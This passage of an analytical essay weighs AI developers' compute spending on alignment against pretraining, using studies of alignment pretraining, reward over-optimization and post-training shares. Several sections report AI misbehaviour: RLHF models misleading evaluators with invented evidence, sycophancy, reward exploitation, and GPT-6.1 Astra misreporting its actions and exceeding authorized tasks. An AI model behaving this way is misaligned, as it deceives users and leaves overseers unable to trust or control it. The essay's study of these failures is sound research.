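R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, C₀, and B is the number of points that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds. B was larger for models pretrained on more text, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Longer pretraining gave a model a better starting point and also larger gains from the same increase in reinforcement learning compute. The researchers saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

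Although pretraining and reinforcement learning are complements, a developer still has to divide a budget between them. In the chess experiments with a 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's share of compute at the best observed results rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. With little compute, it was better to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak model. With more compute, additional pretraining helped less, and a larger share for reinforcement learning gave better results. Chess puzzles are very different from alignment, and these percentages don't show how to divide a language model's budget.

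### Alignment during pretraining

Behavior that a model learns with little training may also be easy to lose. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard, et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies learned in pretraining, then tests whether developers could shape those tendencies from the start.

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text's AI-related content. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved either well or badly. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how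 often it chose the misaligned one.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference remained after all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the text about well-behaved AI lowered scores on seven standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 points on average.

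These results suggest that some alignment is hard to add at the end of training, but they don't prove it. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about harmful requests and toxic language, while the test scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training that targeted those problems might have closed the gap. The models were also small, and the test had them choose between two written options, which is much easier to measure than what a capable system does over a long task. Oddly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

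The timing also mattered less than the main result implies. Tice and colleagues took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, less than 0.2% of its earlier training. Half of these tokens came from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. This is another alignment method that takes little compute, although the researchers first had to generate the documents with other language models. A developer who adopts it will use compute for alignment before post-training begins, and a ratio like OpenAI's would count that compute as part of training the base model.

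## Whether higher preference means better alignment

InstructGPT was trained on labelers' preferences, and those preferences were also the main test of the result. Labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, which is evidence of better alignment only if labelers prefer aligned answers. They mostly do when an answer is easy to judge. But when a flattering or mistaken answer looks good, training on preferences can raise a model's ratings without making it more truthful, and sometimes makes it less truthful.

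### What InstructGPT's labelers rewarded

Part of the gain was an improvement in alignment by almost any definition. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the text the customer supplies, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often.

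The preference results contain almost no evidence about harm, because harmful outputs were too rare on customers' prompts to reveal significant differences between the models. The researchers also used RealToxicityPrompts, a public test of how readily a model writes toxic text. When both models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, they performed about the same. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Training had made the model better at following instructions of every kind, and labelers had put helpfulness first even when a request was potentially harmful.

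On the same test, the supervised model was the least toxic of OpenAI's models and also the one labelers liked least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken responses, which may be why labelers disliked it. Still, a developer who chose among these models by preference alone would have rejected the least toxic one.

Preferences are also noisy. If each labeler departs from the team's usual judgment independently and equally often, the 73% agreement rate between labelers implies that a single label matches that judgment about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Some of the other 16% of labels reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes, but no single model can suit everyone when tastes differ.

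In a cross-check, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72% of the time, about as often as one labeler agreed with another, and the choices of other labelers 70% of the time. So a reward model is a fair substitute for a labeler on ordinary answers. It can also learn flaws from the labeling instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedges like this because they told labelers to reward humility.

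### How true reward rises and then falls

Over-optimization means that a model's score on an imperfect measure keeps improving while the model gets worse at what the measure stands for. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those the labelers compared. Reinforcement learning favors whatever answers score highest, and as training continues, the highest scores increasingly result from the reward model's mistakes.

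The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a very small reward model, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge" and the best of 100 was a tornado. The small model scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, while a much larger reward model, used as a check, scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the winner was a pothole, which the larger model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

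Measuring that curve takes more judgments than the researchers could afford to buy from people, so InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the labelers. Its score counted as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then used reinforcement learning to make a 1.2-billion-parameter language model score well on a small reward model, and tracked the true reward as training went on. It followed this formula:

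R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward since the start of reinforcement learning. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, the same divergence that InstructGPT's KL penalty limits. A larger α makes true reward rise faster, and a larger β makes the reward model's errors cancel the gain sooner. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, and the natural logarithm, the curve looks like this:

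| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The small reward model's own score rises roughly in proportion to d over this whole range, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

True reward peaks at log d = α/β − 1, where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero. The reward falls back to zero at log d = α/β. The second distance is e (about 2.7) times the first, whatever the values of α and β.

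Distance also corresponds roughly to compute. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one ends with no gain. Past the peak, more reinforcement learning compute on the same feedback lowers the true reward. InstructGPT's run still ended with a net gain, since people preferred the result to the supervised model. A KL penalty may not help much. In these experiments it had the same effect on true reward as stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

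A better reward model helps. Larger reward models had a lower β and nearly the same α. On the invented example curve, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to a distance of about 10 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1. Fresh labels could help even more. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of training a new reward model after each stretch of training. On the example curve, four rounds of distance 2 gain 5.8, while a single run to distance 8 gains 1.35. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They did not test this, but it fits Anthropic's success with retraining about once a week.

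Buying more labels of the same kind brings smaller gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward a developer could reach grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 11%. The curve still fit well after the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human preferences, or with feedback collected on a model as it improves.

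The same problem occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

All of these experiments assume the labeler is correct and measure how far training drifts from the labeler's judgment. Gao and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation, because labelers can also choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A larger reward model would then learn the labelers' mistakes more accurately.

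### Answers that agree with the user

A model is sycophantic when it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a belief it could have corrected. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

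To find out whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and people were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

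Preferences are therefore only part of the explanation. As Sharma and colleagues applied stronger selection with the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of preference data, including Anthropic's, with an automatic grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. People's choices seem to modestly favor agreement in particular situations, but this doesn't show that they reward flattery in general.

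### Wrong answers that look right

People can also prefer a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this more common. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests.

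The researchers did not intend to produce misleading models. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

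| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators were likely to try.

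Evaluators had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, and would probably have caught more errors with more time. But giving more time to the labelers who supply the training data may not be enough. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and evaluators still misjudged the resulting model's answers more often than not.

InstructGPT was used mainly for open-ended writing, where an answer that a reader likes is usually a good one, so Wen and colleagues' results don't undermine its preference gain there. But the results make it risky to assume that a similar gain on long documents or difficult code would mean better alignment.

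### Two decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals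 from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly contradicted the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. So by OpenAI's own standard, an update that did well with users had made the model less aligned. The case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis early. The damage was also easy to see once millions of people were using the model, and a full rollback took about a day.

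OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behavior than its predecessor did. In some internal tests, it did not accurately disclose which actions it had taken. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

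The model was more capable in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* notes that it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If users receive finished work and a plausible but false account of how the model did it, they have little reason to give a low rating, so preference ratings could easily have missed the problem.

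The coverage does not attribute the deceptive behavior to training on human preferences, and OpenAI said it would look for the root cause. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and apply more reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This avoids the cost of pretraining a new model, an advantage that OpenAI's 2022 argument would predict. But the repair can only work if the reward can distinguish a true account of the model's actions from a false one, and the time it takes is what Leike called the time-to-deployment tax.

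### Whether AI can help people judge

Leike, Schulman and Wu had expected RLHF to fall short in this way, so they proposed training models to criticize other models' answers for human evaluators. Evidence that higher preference does not always mean better alignment is therefore an objection to relying on RLHF alone, which they did not recommend. It can even support their call for more investment, if the money goes to better evaluation.

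Such help can take little compute. Suppose a 175-billion-parameter critic read nine answers to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts and wrote 1,000 tokens of criticism of each answer, with each prompt and answer totaling 2,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this would take about 3.6 petaflop/s-days, or 0.1% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The estimate excludes training the critic and the time people spend reading its comments.

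Careful human judgment costs much more than simple comparisons. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for each correct answer on the reading task and up to $9 on the programming task, 10 to 30 times the 30 cents that Dubois and colleagues paid per comparison. Wen's evaluators still accepted most of the model's wrong answers on the reading task after RLHF.

How well automated help works depends on the failure it has to catch. Sharma and colleagues got more truthful answers from Claude 2's reward model by adding text in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. This takes almost no effort, and it suggests the reward model could recognize truthful answers better than its usual scores implied. Wen and colleagues had less success with probes, which are meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. One probing method had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained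 to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

OpenAI's record since then is also mixed. In 2025 its automated evaluations did not detect the sycophancy that some human testers had sensed, and it added tests for sycophancy afterward. In 2026 its internal tests detected GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports before the public could use the model. But OpenAI also wrote, in a misalignment report quoted by Engadget, that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

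## Whether the ratio holds for current models

Post-training shares for models released since late 2024 have been both below and above OpenAI's 2%. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 0.2% as much processor time on post-training as on pretraining for a model in December 2024, and reported a share of over 10% for a successor a year later. DeepSeek credits the additional compute with better reasoning and tool use, so a higher post-training share is weak evidence that alignment now takes more compute.

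### Post-training shares since 2024

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) for each stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them for a reasoning model trained from the same base model as V3, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives only a ratio. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports both GPU-hours and operations for a small open model from the Italian company Engineering Group.

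| Date | Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.19% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2,664,000 GPU-hours (V3's base model) | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | no figure | no figure | over 10% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
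| March 2026 | EngGPT2, by time | 235,000 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours | 1.7% | Ciarfaglia and colleagues |
| March 2026 | EngGPT2, by operations | 5.5 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.65% | Ciarfaglia and colleagues |

DeepSeek-V3's share is low partly because its pretraining was so long. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about ten times GPT-3's total. Post-training usually performs fewer operations per GPU-hour than pretraining, so V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training probably came to no more than 6.2 × 10^21 operations. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run took 5.2 × 10^21. The amount of post-training compute may therefore have been about the same in 2024 as in 2022, while its ratio to pretraining compute fell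 to roughly a ninth of the earlier value.

The 5,000 hours probably also leave out work that V3 benefited from. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the published costs exclude earlier research.

DeepSeek-R1's 147,000 GPU hours include 101,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a separate model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Creating data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000 hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. Those 41,000 hours are only 1.5% of pretraining, so R1's share depends heavily on whether R1-Zero's hours are included.

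If DeepSeek-V3.2's pretraining used as many GPU-hours as V3's, its post-training used more than 266,000, over 50 times as many as V3's post-training. To explain why open models were falling behind closed ones, DeepSeek's researchers argued that other open developers use too little compute for post-training, which limits their models on hard tasks. If they are right, the leading closed developers were probably already using more.

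Post-training still accounted for under 2% of the processor time used to train EngGPT2, a 2026 model. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and merging the resulting models. The developers separately counted a "mid-training" stage of 12,000 GPU-hours, which used curated data to strengthen reasoning and mathematics. Counting that stage as post-training would raise the share from 1.7% to 6.8% without any change to the model.

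EngGPT2's two ratios differ because pretraining ran at about 21% of the processors' peak speed and post-training at well under 10%. Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the lower figure to token-by-token generation, small batches, frequent synchronization and pauses for evaluation. The DeepSeek ratios are based on processor time, whereas InstructGPT's 1.65% is based on operations, so they are not directly comparable.

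A third unit is calendar time. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts post-training for a 32-billion-parameter model at about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. Days alone don't give post-training's share of compute, because stages can use different numbers of processors.

### Why reinforcement learning came to use more compute

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning relied on a reward model, and a language model trained for a long time against a reward model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training on mathematics problems with known answers needs no reward model, because the language model can put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program can compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, the program runs the code on tests. Nobody has to label the responses, and the check does not become less accurate as the language model changes, although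 weak tests can still accept bad code.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had found them easy to exploit in large-scale training. It instead trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with rules that checked answers and their format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gains like these give developers a reason to keep spending on such training.

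The responses are also much longer. R1-Zero's responses grew during training as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches before answering. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, compared with about 1,000 for InstructGPT.

The model also makes many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write a group of responses to the same question and scores each against the rest:

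advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 responses are correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which to prefer. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one correct response. Hard questions therefore need many attempts, and as the model improves, the questions it can still learn from tend to be harder.

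Agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools, add to the demand for compute. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the researchers assembled about 85,000 such tasks, including 50,275 for web search and 24,667 for fixing software. An agent invented 4,417 of the tasks, such as planning a trip under a budget, each with a program to check the answer. The researchers kept an invented task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts, so even choosing the tasks took compute.

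### A worked example of the compute

The counting rule used earlier for InstructGPT also gives the compute for a run like this:

RL compute ≈ 2NT (writing) + 2NT (KL penalty) + 6NT (updating) + 2MT (scoring)

N is the number of active parameters in the language model, M is the number in the reward model, and T is the total number of tokens:

T = steps × questions per step × attempts per question × average length

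Shen and colleagues use the first three terms for their chess models, which they score with a rule. Checking an answer by rule takes so little compute that the scoring term is close to zero. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the same counts as Shen and colleagues for writing and updating.

R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated 5.3 million responses, about 21 times as many as InstructGPT. The table below gives the compute for an assumed average of 8,000 tokens per response, and for the extreme case in which every response reached the length limit. It excludes question tokens.

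| | Average of 8,000 tokens | Every response at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 43 billion | 211 billion |
| Writing | 3.2 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| KL penalty | 3.2 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Updating | 9.5 × 10^21 | 4.7 × 10^22 |
| Scoring by rule | about 0 | about 0 |
| Total operations | 1.6 × 10^22 | 7.8 × 10^22 |
| Share of V3's pretraining operations | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The R1-Zero run took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, which is more than its share of operations even in the extreme case. With an average of 8,000 tokens, each GPU-hour of reinforcement learning performed about an eighth as many counted operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining, so R1-Zero's share of operations would be less than a third of InstructGPT's 1.65%. Much of the apparent rise in the ratio from InstructGPT to R1 may therefore come from measuring InstructGPT in operations and R1 in processor time.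 Processor time is the more useful measure for a developer paying for GPUs.

A reward model would require additional compute. DeepSeek used one with the same architecture as R1 to judge helpfulness in R1's later training. If a model of that size scored every response in this example, M would equal N and total compute would rise by a fifth.

### How much of this compute goes to alignment

Only some post-training compute goes to alignment. A run that rewards correct proofs and working code counts toward the post-training share, but it mainly improves the model's abilities. OpenAI's argument depends on the share spent on preferences and conduct, which developers seldom publish.

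DeepSeek-R1's training schedule allows a rough estimate of the compute spent on preferences. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400. Even if that stage had used all 41,000 of R1's GPU-hours, those 400 steps would have taken about 9,600 GPU-hours, assuming all steps took equally long. That is 0.36% of V3's pretraining and under 7% of the 147,000 hours in the table. The 400 steps also included reasoning problems, so the share spent on preferences was even smaller. The estimate leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which also shapes how a model answers, and may leave out training the reward models.

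DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because its researchers found that more steps with the preference reward could lead the model to exploit it. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek could easily have bought more compute, but it did not have a reward that would stay reliable under more training. A low alignment share may therefore mean that a developer has run out of useful ways to use compute on alignment, even when the model still behaves badly.

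Training a model to behave as intended can reduce its abilities, and a compute ratio doesn't measure that loss. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in the intended language. Calculating that proportion takes almost no compute. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming performance, a small alignment tax.

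For DeepSeek-V3.2, it is difficult to divide the reinforcement learning compute between alignment and capabilities, even roughly. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in one stage of reinforcement learning, so that training on one would not erase what the model had learned from another. Rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a model scored responses to general requests using a separate grading guide for each prompt. The same updates served all these purposes. An analyst could split the compute in proportion to the number of tokens of each kind, but would still have to decide how to count a programming task that also taught the model to report its work honestly.

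Even a published figure for alignment compute would not show what the compute achieved. The information company Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models by further training open Qwen models. With Imperial College London, it also produced Snowdon, a version of the same Qwen model retrained for different values.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, compared the large versions of both with the original. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

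| Test | Original Qwen model | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Snowdon became far more politically neutral but did much worse on the other two tests, and its average over the three fell from 71.4 to 68.7. The finished Thomson model recovered most of the loss but still scored below the original on both of those tests. A developer who wanted neutrality would call the values training a success, but one who cared mainly about resistance to misuse might consider it a step backward, however little compute it used.

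Compute was a minor part of Thomson's total cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that the GPUs for the larger model's final run cost less than $450,000, out of about $40 million for the whole project, which included staff, outside experts and research that later models can reuse. They do not say how much of the $40 million went to values.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

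A developer who can still choose how long to pretrain needs to know which split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning gives the best model, whatever split other developers use. Shen and colleagues tested this in a July 2026 study of chess models with 20 million, 50 million, 200 million and 680 million parameters. They took copies of each model from different points in pretraining, gave them the same supervised fine-tuning, and ran reinforcement learning on each copy for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They then looked for the combination that scored best at each total compute budget.

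For the smallest model, the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning shifted as the budget grew, with reinforcement learning's share rising from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to their results to predict the best split at other model sizes. Reinforcement learning's predicted share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million.

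Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns in these experiments, since each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. The best split is where moving a little compute in either direction would not raise the score.

These splits maximize the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning helped the larger models only a little, and using the same compute for pretraining often helped more. The best way to divide compute within reinforcement learning also depends on the measure. In Wilhelm and Kao's experiments on mathematics problems, the split that maximized final-answer accuracy often gave more compute to updates than the split that maximized scores for reasoning quality.

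The direction of the chess result is more useful for large models than its percentages are. The fitted formula covers budgets up to 10^21 operations, and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took over 3,000 times that. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, a program can check every move exactly, and playing well doesn't require knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models, and say that the trend could differ at larger scale. They trained one language model, on mathematical text, but did not work out the best split for it.

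DeepSeek's rising share is consistent with that trend, though one company's split isn't necessarily the best one. The chess experiments offer even less guidance for alignment, because they reward only correct moves. A developer could follow them exactly and put 28% of its compute into reinforcement learning without using any of it to improve how the model treats people.

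## How much spending on alignment the argument supports

OpenAI's results support paying for a first round of RLHF on a model that has had none. They are not enough to set a budget for alignment. Even when the work is cheap, how much to spend depends on what additional money would achieve and on whether someone else would have paid for the work anyway.

### What the next dollar would have bought

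RLHF put the largest InstructGPT model 1.7 points ahead of GPT-3, on the scale that converts preference rates into leads. The run used 60 petaflop/s-days, so it gained an average of 0.028 points per petaflop/s-day. Making GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger had improved preference by less than a good prompt did (0.8 points), which works out to less than 0.0003 points per petaflop/s-day.

But when Ouyang and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model beyond 256,000 responses, they found no further benefit. If the same holds for the largest model, doubling its run would have used another 60 petaflop/s-days without improving it. The average return over the doubled run would still have been 0.014 points, far above the return on scaling.

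Training longer on the same material also failed to help elsewhere in the project. The reward model quickly overfitted if trained on the comparisons more than once. Reward scores for the model fine-tuned on the public FLAN collection leveled off after about 400,000 examples, less than half the number it was trained on.

New kinds of data looked more promising. When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of questioning the premise. They suspect that too few training prompts contained false assumptions and believe adversarial data (examples collected to expose a model's failures) could greatly reduce such mistakes.

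Suppose they had added 1,000 prompts of this kind. At the earlier estimates of 26 minutes per prompt and $10 to $50 an hour, the labeling would have taken about 433 hours and cost $4,000 to $22,000. If GPT-3's final pretraining run cost $12 million, another RLHF run would have cost about $198,000. The labels would have added only 2% to 11% to that cost, but without them the second run would probably have achieved very little.

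### Why a low price does not set the share

Even if further alignment work is useful, a low price is not in itself a reason to spend a larger share of the budget on it. Suppose that a model's value depends on scale S and alignment A, each in units that the developer can buy:

value = S^0.8 × A^0.2

With these invented exponents, 1% more scale raises the value by about 0.8%, and 1% more alignment raises it by about 0.2%. Let the developer spend a share a of budget B on alignment. If a unit of scale costs 1 and a unit of alignment costs p, then:

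value = B × (1 − a)^0.8 × a^0.2 / p^0.2

The price p divides the value by the same factor whatever share the developer chooses, so it doesn't affect which share is best. At the best share, moving a dollar in either direction brings no gain, so 0.8 / (1 − a) = 0.2 / a, which gives a = 20%. The table below shows what a budget of 100 buys.

| Price of alignment | Share spent on alignment | Scale bought | Alignment bought | Value |
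|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80 | 20 | 60.6 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 80 | 200 | 96.1 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60 | 400 | 87.7 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98 | 20 | 71.3 |

When the price of alignment falls by a factor of ten, the developer should keep alignment's share of spending at 20% and buy ten times as much of it. Doubling the share to 40% would make the model less valuable, and so would cutting it to 2%, which would buy only as much alignment as before.

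At a share of 2%, the next dollar spent on alignment would add about 12 times as much value as the next dollar spent on scale. That would be a good reason to spend more, but that multiple depends on the exponents. Neither InstructGPT's compute ratio nor the low price of an RLHF run provides an estimate of them.

The result also depends on whether alignment can substitute for scale. In each case below, the best share is 20% when a unit of alignment costs as much as a unit of scale.

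| Value of the model | Best share at a price of 1 | Best share at a price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| S^0.8 × A^0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| (2√S + √A)², where each can readily replace the other | 20% | 71% |
| S, but only if A is at least 20 | 20% | 2% |
| S, but only if A is at least a quarter of S | 20% | 2.4% |

The second row is the most favorable to OpenAI's argument. Alignment replaced the need for a larger model in many of OpenAI's customers' writing tasks, but not in translation.

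In the third row, alignment has to reach a fixed threshold, and further alignment adds no value. A developer might reason this way about a system that could cause serious harm, because being slightly more useful can't make up for being unsafe. If alignment gets cheaper, its share of spending falls, because the developer meets the requirement for less and spends the rest on scale.

If the threshold is higher and the system needs 200 units of alignment at a price of 1 each, a budget of 100 is too small, and the developer should not build the system yet. If the price falls to 0.1, the same alignment costs 20 and the project fits the budget. A low price can therefore justify going ahead with a project without justifying a larger share of spending on alignment than the threshold requires.

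### Turning more compute into more alignment

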